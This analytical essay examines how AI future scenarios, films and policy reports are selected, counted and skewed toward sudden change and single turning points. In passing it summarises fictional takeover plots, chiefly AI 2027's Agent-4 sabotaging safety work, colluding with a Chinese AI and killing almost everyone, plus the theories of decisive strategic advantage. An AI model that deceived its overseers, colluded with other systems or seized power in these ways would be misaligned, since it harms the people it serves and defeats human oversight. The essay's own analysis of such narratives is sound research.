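# Selection effects in which AI futures get written and circulated

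## What AI scenarios are, and how a collection of them can be skewed

An AI scenario is a connected account of how a future with advanced artificial intelligence might unfold. Some are fifty-page narratives that go month by month, while others are short sketches in a government report that presents several conflicting futures. Officials use scenarios to test policies, researchers use them to find flaws in their own plans, and a few have reached a mass audience.

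People write down only a small share of the futures that could happen. The published ones may lean towards sudden change, dramatic endings, single decisive moments and a contest between the United States and China, and may leave out slow, mixed or dull futures. To judge whether they do, and what to conclude if so, a reader first needs to know what sort of text a scenario is and what a fair collection would look like.

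### Kinds of scenario

*Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to the academic field of futures studies, describes "scenario" as one of the field's most basic concepts, but a contested one. Some early scenario writers would not have called anything predictive a scenario. The guide sorts scenarios by what the user needs to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. AI scenarios can be sorted the same way, with fiction as an additional type.

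A best-guess story predicts what will happen. At each step, its writers choose what they think is most likely to happen next, and they invite readers to check the story against events. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say their goal in *AI 2027* is predictive accuracy.

A set of contrasting scenarios describes what can happen. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has five. They range from a new "AI winter", meaning a collapse of interest and investment, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates rapidly because AI does the research that improves AI. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, has four, from stalled to accelerated progress. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from GO-Science, the British government's science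 office, presents its scenarios as tools for testing policy and adds that the real future may mix elements of all of them. The share of scenarios with a given outcome is therefore not its probability, so one intelligence explosion among CFG's five scenarios does not mean that CFG forecasts a 20% chance of one.

A recommendation in story form describes how to reach a target. The writers assume that somebody makes the right choices and work out what would follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, calls the method "scenario scrutiny". He told the legal publication Lawfare in a podcast interview that many plans prove unworkable once someone thinks through how they would go in practice.

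Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, acknowledges that novels and films can widen a reader's horizons. But novelists and filmmakers have to entertain to earn a living, and neither audiences nor critics judge their work mainly on how well it prepares anyone for the future. Fiction and forecasting can overlap, though. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style, and his co-authors credit him with the fun parts.

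### *AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A*

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. At first AI agents are clumsy and unreliable. By early 2027 OpenBrain's systems are taking over its coding and then its research, and each system speeds up work on the next. China steals one of them. By September the newest, Agent-4, outperforms human AI researchers and has goals its makers did not intend. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging safety work, and a whistleblower tells the press. With DeepCent two months behind, a committee of company and government figures must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, and the successor wins the trust of politicians and generals. It makes a secret bargain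 with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the system they build together kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Outside experts join, and OpenBrain switches to models whose reasoning people can read. It goes on to build a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) that obeys the committee. The committee mostly uses this power well, and the American AI makes a deal with a hostile Chinese one, giving it a share of the resources of space.

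The vote is a clear example of a turning point, a single event or decision on which the whole outcome depends. The story is also a fast takeoff, because AI goes from roughly human-level to superintelligent in about a year. The authors reached the race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They then added the slowdown ending because they wanted a more hopeful finish from roughly the same premises, and they recommend neither. This method gives no reason to treat the two endings as equally likely.

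*AI 2040: Plan A* came out in July 2026 from the same group, a non-profit called the AI Futures Project. It has six authors, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Without intervention, the companies in the story would build superintelligence in 2030. Instead, the American and Chinese governments strike a deal that neither can secretly break. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of an *AI 2027* co-author, explains how the deal works. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. They raise the permitted level of AI in step, then pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the greatest human geniuses. Working under heavy guard, these systems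 cure diseases, enrich everyone and study alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Around 2040, governments give the AIs the final say on matters such as nuclear weapons, while people keep control of ordinary policy, and superintelligence follows soon after. The plan does not delay superintelligence much longer because treaties decay and a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could become dangerous in a little over a decade. The scenario assumes that the American government makes only good choices, but everyone else is meant to behave believably.

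The default date of 2030 is only partly a revised forecast. It is the median estimate of Kokotajlo's co-author Thomas Larsen, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he expects superintelligence sooner. The group was unsure and wanted its scenarios to start from different default years. The dates in a collection of published scenarios therefore can't all be read as their writers' forecasts.

### How a future gets into the collection

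A selection effect is a difference between a sample and what people take it to represent, caused by how items got into the sample. Suppose ten buses leave a station, one carrying 60 passengers and nine carrying 5 each. In a survey of all 105 passengers, 60 of them, or 57%, will truthfully report a crowded bus, even though only one bus in ten is crowded. The survey gives a false picture of the buses because the crowded bus has more passengers to answer it.

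Scenarios pass through several stages of selection before they reach a reader. In a gradual future, AI changes society over many years without a turning point. For example, it might change clinics, tax offices and law firms at different speeds over twenty-five years, while some towns gain, others lose, and parliaments amend the law several times. This example is also a case of muddling through, in which partial fixes, uneven results and repeated adjustment lead to neither catastrophe nor utopia.

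Someone has to imagine a scenario before anyone can write it. Avin observes that people draw on tropes older than the current AI boom when they imagine the distant future. Those tropes bring to mind robot armies and benevolent thinking machines more readily than ordinary settings such as tax offices. Astral Codex Ten complains that people also cannot picture what it would look like for AI to go well.

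Writing the scenario then takes a lot of time. The AI Futures Project spent most of its time for a year on *Plan A*. For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. A team will therefore write only a handful of detailed scenarios, and it will pick futures it thinks are worth a year of work.

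Writers cut more material when they publish. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year forecast that he had meant to extend to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. By his own account, he lost his nerve and published only as far as 2026. *Plan A* puts its account of how humanity might share out the galaxies in an epilogue and a supplement. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team moved it there because they feared it would put off policymakers in Washington. This filter worked against the more extravagant material, so not every filter favours drama.

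After publication, readers decide what to pass on. Rodriguez and Cox, who made a video about *Plan A*, say that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance. Avin, writing about fiction, warns that attention goes overwhelmingly to the most popular works and that a popular story can crowd out subtler ones. Forecasts may spread differently from fiction.

Finally, a collection can be skewed by what people remember of each scenario, or at least by what remains when someone sums it up in a line. Axios introduced *AI 2027* as a report predicting dire outcomes. But in the authors' summary, the slowdown ending includes a public release of the AI and a period of rapid growth and prosperity, though also a small committee with power over everyone. The title has caused trouble too, and many more people will have seen it than the note the authors added in November 2025.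 In that note, they explained that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, and that their medians, the years by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later.

Small preferences multiply across these filters. Let *r* be how many times as likely a filter is to let through a sudden future as a gradual one. The final ratio of sudden to gradual futures is the starting ratio times *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃ × *r*₄ × *r*₅. If the two kinds start out equal and every *r* is 1.25, an invented figure, the result is 1.25⁵, or about three sudden futures for each gradual one, even though no single filter would look badly biased. The published set, meaning all the AI scenarios a reader could find, has passed only the first three filters. The scenarios a typical reader has in mind have passed all five, so they can be skewed even if the published set is balanced.

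### Skewed compared with what?

A collection of AI scenarios can only be called skewed relative to a baseline, a standard for what it should contain. People who argue about AI scenarios use at least three baselines, often without naming them. The likelihood baseline requires each kind of future to appear roughly in proportion to its probability. The importance baseline requires each kind to appear in proportion to how much thinking about it would improve decisions, which can justify heavy attention to an outcome judged unlikely but with very large consequences. The coverage baseline requires every substantially different kind of future to appear at least once.

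An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose only three kinds of future are possible, their chances are known, and a government planner can score the benefit of being ready for each. The importance weight of each future is its chance multiplied by that benefit, which gives 0.1 × 70 = 7 for catastrophe, 0.6 × 5 = 3 for gradual change, and 0 for a stall, which in this example needs no preparation. The planner then finds ten published scenarios.

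| Kind of future | Chance | Benefit of being ready | Fair number by likelihood | Fair number by importance | Fair number by coverage | Scenarios found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden catastrophe | 10% | 70 | 1 | 7 | at least 1 | 7 |
| Gradual, mixed change | 60% | 5 | 6 | 3 | at least 1 | 3 |
| AI progress stalls | 30% | 0 | 3 | 0 | at least 1 | 0 |

The collection is badly skewed if scenarios should appear in proportion to their likelihood, which would justify only one catastrophe instead of seven. The mix is exactly right if they should be weighted by importance. If the aim is to cover the range of possible futures, the collection falls short because nobody wrote about a stall. Replacing one catastrophe with a stall would fill that gap, but the mix would no longer match the scenarios' importance.

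None of the baselines is easy to apply to a real collection of scenarios. Judging a collection by likelihood requires forecasts that are themselves in dispute, and judging it by importance requires those forecasts plus a judgement of the stakes. Judging it by coverage requires only a list of the kinds of scenario, but somebody has to decide what goes on the list. CFG arranges its five cases by the speed of AI progress and by how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. A set can cover both dimensions well and still leave out, for example, most of the world's countries.

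The baseline should also suit the kind of scenario. *AI 2027* was offered as a forecast, so it is reasonable to ask whether it is likely. CFG chose its cases for diversity as well as plausibility, so it matters less if one of them is improbable than if two are nearly the same. *Plan A* is a recommendation, and Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that will probably not listen.

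### Over-represented, improbable, or overwritten

People discussing skew tend to confuse three claims: that a kind of future is over-represented, that it is improbable, and that people should write about it less. The planner's table separates them.

If seven of the ten scenarios in a collection end in catastrophe and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the collection over-represents catastrophe by the likelihood baseline. If the chance is 70%, the same collection is fair. Nobody can therefore work out the chance from the count alone, and a reader who concludes from it that catastrophe is 70% likely has assumed that scenarios appear in proportion to their likelihood. It is also a mistake to conclude that a frightening future is unlikely because frightening stories get extra help reaching readers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "good-story bias" for finding a future more believable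 because it would make a good story. This bias can inflate belief in an outcome without making the outcome any less likely, so the arguments for that outcome still need answering.

Whether people should write less about a particular future depends on what scenarios are for. The planner has good reason to want seven catastrophe scenarios even if the chance of catastrophe is 10%. A pension fund deciding whether to finance data centres might want several scenarios in which AI progress stalls, and could do without most of the catastrophes. Over-representation also doesn't have to mean that anyone should stop writing, because adding sixty scenarios of other kinds would bring the seven catastrophes down to a tenth of the collection.

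## What counts of films, fiction and reports show

Finding out whether published AI futures lean one way requires choosing a set of works and classifying each one. Scholars, bloggers and fans have done this many times for films but rarely for forecasts and policy reports, which are the scenarios that officials and researchers use. In the film counts, the films are less gloomy than the genre's reputation suggests, and the results depend heavily on which films the counters include.

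### How AI films end

Andrew Maynard, who studies emerging technology at Arizona State University, has challenged the common belief that films about AI are mostly dystopian. He compiled a corpus of 169 feature films from 31 countries, released between 1927 and 2026, in which AI is a main driver of the plot. Posting as 2020science (2026), he explained in *AI movies and dystopian/utopian futures* that he made the corpus because he had struggled to find a good database of films in which AI brings about a dystopian or utopian future. He sorts the futures into eight categories, which should leave room for films that are neither utopian nor dystopian.

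A separate count on the fan site Fictionphile supports the challenge with numbers. Boyd's *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom* sorts 157 films by what AI has done to humanity by the end. In 20 of them (13%), people are extinct, enslaved or otherwise permanently under machine rule. In 81 (52%), AI becomes dangerous and somebody stops it. In the other 56 (36%), AI causes no such catastrophe.

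Whether those films are mostly dystopian depends on whether they are judged by the dangers they show or by how they end. AI becomes a serious danger in 101 of the 157 (64%), but humanity survives in 137 (87%). Maynard's challenge holds up well if the question is how the films end, but it is also right to say that most AI films show AI as a danger. Humanity can also survive into a bad future. Boyd files both *Blade Runner*, in which police hunt down artificial people, and *WALL-E*, with its helpless humans on a cruise ship in space, under "no doom". The rarity of completed catastrophe in his figures therefore doesn't mean that good futures are common in films.

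The data have some flaws. Boyd's article gives the total as 61 films in one place, and it defines a fourth outcome, an unresolved threat, that has no films in the tally. But full doom would need another 59 films to become a majority, so ordinary sorting errors would not change the main finding.

For Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI*, in 2018, the designer Christopher Noessel scored the tone of 120 films and television shows from −2 (very negative about AI) to +2 (very positive). He gave the *Transformers* films 0 because their good machines balance their bad ones, and *Star Trek: The Next Generation* +2 because of Data, its likeable android. The average score was slightly below zero. It started very low, with *Metropolis* in 1927, and drifted upwards over the next ninety years. An average near zero doesn't show that the futures depicted were moderate, because sixty shows at −2 and sixty at +2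 would also average zero.

The two methods can give different results for the same film. Boyd counts the threat in the first *Terminator* as averted because the heroine survives, though with some hesitation because the war with the machines is still to come. Noessel scored the series as very negative at its start because nothing in it offsets the evil AI. Both readings are reasonable, so a researcher who wanted a more negative or more positive total could get one by choosing between them.

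Some of the pattern may have little to do with AI. The Pudding's *who killed the world?* (2024) drew on the top 200 science-fiction films and shows of each decade since the 1950s. In its typical 1950s film, a mysterious threat to humanity appears and the heroes use science and technology to defeat it. Most of Boyd's "threat averted" films have the same plot, with AI as the threat. To find out what filmmakers think of AI in particular, someone would have to code a matching set of films about asteroids, plagues and aliens in the same way.

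### When the search is for films "about AI"

Most of these counts are of films chosen because they are about AI, and that choice may itself favour disaster. When AI is central to a film, the plot usually depends on AI causing trouble. When AI is in the background, it can simply work. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI does harm in 50% of the films centred on it and in 20% of the films where it stays in the background. AI would then do harm in 50% of a sample of only AI-centred films, but in 35% of a sample with equal numbers of both kinds, even though filmmakers' opinions of AI are the same in both cases.

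The published selection rules favour films in which AI matters to the plot. Maynard required AI to drive the story. Noessel explains his choices in Sci-fi Interfaces' *What AI Stories Aren’t We Telling (That We Should Be)?*. He began with a list from a workshop in Norway, added titles from Wikipedia and IMDb, and then dropped comedies, because it is hard to tell which parts of the AI belong to the joke. He also dropped technology he considered mundane, such as the doors in *Star Trek*, which sense who is approaching and even seem to judge whether the person wants to come in. The doors bring small benefits and almost no risk, so they had no bearing on his question of what lessons the public might take from science fiction. But a gradual future would contain many such machines, and his rule removed them before he scored anything.

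A better test would start with all films and look for AI in them. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, an analysis from a data newsletter, comes close. Its author trained a model to read more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries, find any AI character and classify it as friend or foe. AI appeared in nearly 15% of this decade's mainstream films. The AI was a villain about half the time, a share that has barely changed in seventy years.

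The wider search finds less disaster, about 50% against the 64% of Boyd's films in which AI becomes a serious danger. This is what we would expect if searching for films about AI selects for disaster. The comparison is loose because the newsletter counts villains, and a robot can be a villain without endangering humanity. By that easier standard, Boyd's share might be higher than 64% and the gap wider. The wider search also misses much of the harmless AI in the background, because it uses a model to read plot summaries, and people who write those summaries leave out machines that don't affect the plot. Selection for disaster is plausible, but these figures are too rough to correct for it.

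The same thing could happen with nonfiction. A search for "AI scenarios" finds texts in which AI is the main driver of change. It will tend to miss forecasts about pensions or hospital staffing in which AI is one influence among several. Those forecasts are where a reader might expect to find AI treated as an ordinary technology.

### What kinds of AI the stories contain

Films and novels lean more clearly towards one kind of machine. Noessel found far more AI of roughly human ability than either narrow AI, which does a single job, or superintelligence, and more robots than AI without a body. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Wright, 2022) summarises a computational study in which Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues found a similar pattern and identified four types. The most common, the human type, looks and talks like a person, takes an independent role in society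 and is often a metaphor for people. The machine type is automatic and mostly does not learn. The buddy type helps people with tasks or extends their thinking, and the infrastructure type runs things such as buildings and helps people and machines decide together.

Buddies and infrastructure resemble the AI of a gradual future much more than human-like robots do. Their relative scarcity fits the idea that fiction under-represents such futures, but only loosely, because the type of AI in a story doesn't determine how quickly its world changes. A novelist can put a human-like robot into a slow, uneventful century or have an infrastructure system fail overnight and kill a city's residents.

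In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) tried to reduce the role of personal judgement. They searched IMDb for films on robots and artificial intelligence, found 113, and collected 565 pages of synopses. Software then split the text into 3,957 short units and grouped those with similar vocabulary. It sorted 73% of the units into six classes, and the researchers looked at the words and films in each class before naming it.

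| Class | Share of classified text | Typical words | Typical films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonist | 27.1% | gun, shoot, truck, door | *Terminator* series, *RoboCop* |
| Support | 22.1% | ship, rebel, battle, planet | *Star Wars* series |
| Relationship | 16.8% | human, created, scientist, future | *Blade Runner*, *Ghost in the Shell* |
| Production | 14.0% | must, need, know, suggest | *Interstellar*, *The Imitation Game* |
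| Rule | 11.8% | matrix, phone, answer, why | *The Matrix* series |
| Institution | 8.3% | president, soviet, military, system | *Colossus*, *WarGames* |

The percentages are shares of synopsis text, so a film with a long synopsis weighs more than one with a short one, and the 27% figure does not mean that 27% of AI films have an AI antagonist. The software also sorted the text by vocabulary, not by outcome. Words like "truck" and "gun" identify an action film, whoever the aggressor is. The class in which AI helps humanity has a vocabulary of battles and destroyed planets, and the danger in *Interstellar* is a failing food supply and climate, which AI did not cause. The researchers also used their own judgement to name the classes.

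The best-known academic survey covers both fiction and nonfiction. Cave and Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) draws on 300 works and sorts what people imagine about AI into four pairs of a hope and a matching fear:

- much longer lives, and the loss of one's identity
- a life free of work, and becoming redundant
- having one's desires met by AI, and people no longer needing each other
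- power over others, and machines that turn against their makers

Cave and Dihal chose these pairs to map a range of ideas. Because every hope comes with a fear, the scheme looks balanced whether or not the 300 works are. It is useful for checking coverage, and it already suggests a gap, because all eight entries are large transformations of human life. A future in which AI makes insurance claims quicker and customer service worse has no obvious place among them.

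The country figures are more one-sided. American companies produced or co-produced 103 of Noessel's 120 shows, or 86%. India, which makes nearly three times as many films as the United States, had four shows on the list, and Nigeria, the second-largest producer, had none. Noessel warns that his sources probably favour English-language work, so some of the gap will come from the search. Maynard's list covers 31 countries and Noessel's covers 18, which suggests that a wider search finds more. But Noessel's search would have to have missed a great many films from other countries to account for the whole American lead.

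### Forecasts and policy reports

There appears to be no systematic count of nonfiction AI scenarios by pace, ending or leading country. Anyone who says that most published forecasts describe sudden change, end in catastrophe, or focus on the United States and China is therefore generalizing from the ones they happen to know.

The nearest thing to a count is *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), a review of academic papers. The review searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists, for full papers from January 2015 to January 2025 that use scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. Of 555 records, 59 qualified. AI was the main subject of 21, of which 20 came out in 2022 or later.

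| Main purpose of the scenarios | Papers |
|---|---|
| Learn what users and others affected need and value | 22 |
| Help marginalised groups imagine technological futures | 12 |
| Provoke ethical reflection | 10 |
| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 |
| Explore reactions to novel technologies | 5 |

Only 10 of the 59 (17%) were mainly about threats. The subjects are often close to daily life. In one paper, older people say how a voice assistant should behave when it gives health information. In another, researchers ask whether chatbots could meet the healthcare needs of migrant workers. In a third, journalists play a game like Dungeons & Dragons to work out what they need from a deepfake detector. In nearly half of the papers, people without professional expertise wrote the scenarios, alone or with experts.

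These texts are AI scenarios by any ordinary definition, and including them would make the published set look much less dramatic than *AI 2027* suggests. They are also short, scattered through conference proceedings, and unlikely to have reached more than a small fraction of *AI 2027*'s readership. Barnett and colleagues counted the scenarios by purpose and degree of public participation, so their figures don't show how many are gradual or end well. The screening was careful, and two people who sorted the same abstracts agreed almost perfectly. But the search covered only one library and only papers in English, and it left out law, philosophy and futures studies, where much scenario writing is done.

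Other scholars have studied fewer texts in more detail. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares rival narratives about AI using a fixed list of questions, such as who wins and loses, whether AI continues earlier technology or breaks with it, and whether people have any say in where it goes. It covers people who warn of human extinction, accelerationists who want AI built as fast as possible, and critical scholars who doubt that reform can work. It concludes that each narrative treats AI's path as already fixed and narrows policy debate to extreme scenarios. If that is right, people who fear extinction are not the only ones who lean towards extremes. But groups known for strong positions are likely to tell strong stories. A study of civil servants or hospital managers might have found something milder.

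*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) critiques claims about AI's power and promise and mostly leaves fiction aside. It describes itself as a spotlight analysis rather than a systematic mapping. That is a reasonable way to criticise influential ideas, but readers can't use its selection of narratives to estimate how common each one is.

Reviews of forecasting also select which scenarios readers see. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives two examples of recent influential scenarios, *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the second, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2030 through larger models and better algorithms. In both, AI rapidly improves AI. Because the review chose its examples for their influence, a newcomer who began with it would first read about two fast futures.

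### Eight scenarios and sets, coded

Without a proper count, a small coded table can at least show what one would involve. Three of its entries are sets of contrasting scenarios.

GO-Science has five scenarios for 2030. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", powerful open-source systems spread late in the decade and bring both benefits and accidents. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", narrower systems replace workers and the public turns against AI. In "AI 'Wild West'", many people have moderately capable systems, and the authorities struggle to keep up with misuse. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a company releases something that looks like AGI, and nobody can be sure it is safe. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slow and use is patchy.

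CFG calls its five scenarios Arms Race, Big AI, Diplomacy, Plateau and Take-off. Plateau is a new AI winter, and Take-off is an intelligence explosion. The other three differ mainly in who controls the most advanced systems: competing states in Arms Race, a few large companies in Big AI, and countries working together in Diplomacy.

In the table, a sudden pace means a fast takeoff, lasting about a year or less. The eight rows are well-known texts chosen as illustrations, not a random sample.

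| Scenario or set | Pace | Ending | Turning point | Leading countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Sudden | AI kills almost everyone | Committee vote | United States and China |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Sudden | Prosperity, with power in a few hands | The same vote | United States and China |
| *Plan A* | Held back by agreement until about 2040 | Good | Deal between two governments | United States and China |
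| *Situational Awareness* | Sudden | Open | Arguably, Washington taking charge of AGI | United States and China |
| Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast | Gradual | Stops in 2026, before AGI | None | Several rival blocs |
| GO-Science, five scenarios | From slow progress to apparent AGI by 2030 | Mixed, with neither extinction nor utopia | None common to the set | Differs between cases |
| CFG, five scenarios | From AI winter to intelligence explosion | Differs between cases | Differs between cases | Differs between cases |
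| OECD, four scenarios | From stalled to accelerated | Stops at 2030 | None | No country leads |

All four of the stories that reach superintelligence have the United States and China in the lead, and three of the four are sudden. None of the single stories includes a future in which AI stalls or disappoints, while each of the three sets of scenarios does. The published futures therefore include undramatic ones, but mostly as one case among several in documents from official bodies and think tanks.

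That pattern depends partly on which documents the table includes and how they are counted. Four of the eight rows come from Kokotajlo or his group, so the table partly reflects one group's habits. Replacing *Situational Awareness* with an essay that predicts slow change would noticeably alter the pattern, and so would splitting the sets into separate scenarios. The eight rows come from seven documents containing nineteen scenarios. A stalled future appears in three of the seven documents (43%) but makes up only three of the nineteen scenarios (16%), and a headline could correctly use either figure.

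Even pace, which looks like the most objective column, requires judgement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls a takeoff slow if progress is continuous and observable, even when it is faster than exponential, and fast if capability jumps in a way that outpaces outside observers. In *AI 2027* each system builds on the one before, month by month, which sounds continuous. But the most important systems are working inside one company before the public knows about them. The scenario is plainly fast by the one-year rule, but two careful coders could disagree under the review's definition. A real study would have at least two people code every text separately and would publish how often they agreed.

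### Works made, works watched and futures never written

A count of titles gives an obscure film the same weight as a blockbuster. If each of Boyd's 20 full-doom films had, hypothetically, five times the audience of each of his other 137, full doom would make up 13% of the films but 42% of the viewings. Counts of works made are right for studying what filmmakers imagine, but audience figures are more useful for studying what the public has in mind, and most of these studies don't have them.

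In *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, Valdivia Alonso (2026) considered only films with at least 200,000 votes on IMDb, which left nine. The rebellious AIs tend to be independent AGIs in very violent films, while stories in which AI does care or management work lean towards coexistence. This threshold keeps the selection close to what large audiences know, or at least the part of the audience that votes on an English-language website. Nine films are too few for percentages, and Valdivia Alonso presents them as an illustrative corpus.

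Series also distort counts. Noessel's list has a separate entry for each of five *Terminator* films and five *Transformers* films, but only one for all of *Doctor Who*. He acknowledges that this gives some franchises too much weight, but says the remedy, timing how many minutes each show spends on AI, was impractical. Sequels, updates and alternative endings cause a similar problem in counts of nonfiction.

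Even a good count of existing works leaves out the futures that nobody wrote. If 13% of films end in full doom, we need a baseline to judge whether that is too high. Noessel is unusual in having built one. He listed the lessons an audience might take from each show and the concerns in manifestos and books about AI's real future. He then checked coverage, in the sense used earlier, by comparing the two lists to find concerns that had no stories.

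His method depends on which manifestos he read. He recalls in Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI video* that one more document, the Juvet Agenda, led him to add to both lists the idea that AI will enable or require new models of governance. A fair number of films touched on this idea, but he had no category for them until then. A larger problem is that people write manifestos about things that alarm or excite them. A dull future that no screenwriter wanted and no manifesto mentioned would be missing from both lists, so comparing them would not reveal the omission.

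## Sudden change and single turning points as the usual plot

In the coded table, most stories that reach superintelligence get there suddenly, and in all of them a vote, a deal or a government's decision to take charge arguably settles the outcome. The claim that change will be fast is separate from the claim that one moment will decide the outcome, but readers meet the two together so often that they can look like one idea. The evidence from late 2026 supports the first claim much better than the second.

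### Speed, jumps and turning points

The speed of a change is how long it takes from start to finish. A discontinuity is a jump off the earlier trend, measured in years of ordinary progress made at once. A true turning point separates two possible paths that no later event brings back together.

AI progress can be fast without a sudden jump or a single turning point. Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles every month, growing 4,096-fold in a year. Each month brings the same proportional gain, so there is no jump. Suppose also that six companies in three countries stay within weeks of each other. If one of them stops, the rest carry on and the world ends up in much the same place.

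A sudden jump in AI capability does not necessarily make the whole transition from human-level AI to superintelligence fast. A laboratory might discover an algorithm that delivers four years of ordinary progress in a week. If rivals copied it within months and progress then returned to its old pace, the transition could still take thirty years, and no single decision would have to determine the outcome.

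A turning point can also come after slow, smooth change. Fifty years into steady progress, for example, a world conference might decide by a single vote to give AI systems permanent command of all armed forces. The closest published case in the table is *Plan A*, where the outcome depends on one deal between governments, and that deal keeps progress slow.

A jump also differs from a bend, which changes the rate of progress. After a jump, progress continues at its old rate from a higher level.

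### From Good to *AI 2027*

The British statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism behind this plot in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that outdoes every human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

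This loop can speed up or slow down. If the first round of improvement takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … and never exceeds two years. If improvements get harder to find and each round takes twice as long as the one before, ten rounds take 1,023 years.

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI self-improvement on the blog Overcoming Bias. They disagreed mainly about whether a takeoff would be local, with one project leaving everyone else behind. Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world in weeks or hours, which he called going "FOOM". Hanson replied that ability comes from many separate insights and tools, which people copy and trade, so no single project was likely to pull far ahead. He still thought change could be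 fast. Based on the earlier shifts to farming and industry, he estimated that the next one might have the world economy doubling every month or so.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) connected the speed of a takeoff to who ends up in control. He defined the rate of improvement as the effort going into improving the system divided by how hard it is to improve. Once an AI supplies most of that effort itself, the effort grows with the AI's ability. A project might then gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. If takeoff lasts days, a project that starts a few months early finishes before the next one begins, whereas if it lasts decades, many projects will go through it at the same time. On this account, a faster takeoff makes a turning point more likely, because whoever directs the leading project at the right moment makes the decision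 for everyone.

*AI 2027* has the same structure but a slower pace. Its takeoff lasts about a year, which Bostrom would have classed as moderate because he reserved "fast" for takeoffs lasting minutes, hours or days. The leading company's advantage is small, but the few people on the committee still make the decision.

### Vinding's two biases

Magnus Vinding's *Two biases relevant to expected AI scenarios* (2021) offers a psychological explanation for why the local version of the story appeals to so many people.

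The argument for the first bias starts from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's claim that humans evolved in egalitarian groups, whose members banded together against anyone who tried to dominate them. Boehm infers that human minds are acutely alert to individuals who might seize power. An AI that rises and takes over resembles such an individual, so people may find a story about one more convincing than the evidence warrants.

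The second is mainly a Western bias. According to Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures shape thinking, Westerners are unusually inclined to explain events through individuals and their personal qualities. But he argues that innovation comes mostly from small contributions by many connected people, who often invent the same thing at the same time. Readers raised on stories of heroic inventors will tend to overrate the chance that one inventor outpaces everyone else, and a local takeoff story has the same plot, with an AI project as the inventor.

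The step from Boehm to AI is the weaker of the two arguments, because people who are alert to a danger can notice it often without misjudging how likely it is. Henrich's account of innovation, which is close to Hanson's, is a better reason for doubt, but it may not carry over to AI. A company running a hundred thousand copies of a model that share their results would have something like Henrich's network of minds inside one firm. The cultural part is also testable. If the bias matters, Western writers should produce more stories of a lone front-runner than East Asian writers who expect equally fast progress.

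Vinding presents the biases as reasons to be somewhat more sceptical of FOOM and to re-examine the arguments, but says it would be a mistake to dismiss FOOM because of them. Both biases concern one agent pulling ahead of the rest, so even if he is right about them, AI in general could still improve very quickly.

### How *AI 2027* has scored

The plot may also be common because it is likely to come true. If well-informed writers have good reasons to expect fast progress, they will write many fast scenarios even without any bias. *AI 2027* made enough dated predictions for readers to check its early part against what happened.

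In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) converted each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026 they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace and found most qualitative predictions on schedule. By July more data had raised their preliminary estimate to about 75%.

The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding task that AI can complete grew almost exactly as fast as in a central run of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo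 were grading their own work, but they didn't choose the most flattering summary. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February, and the median prediction was at 84%.

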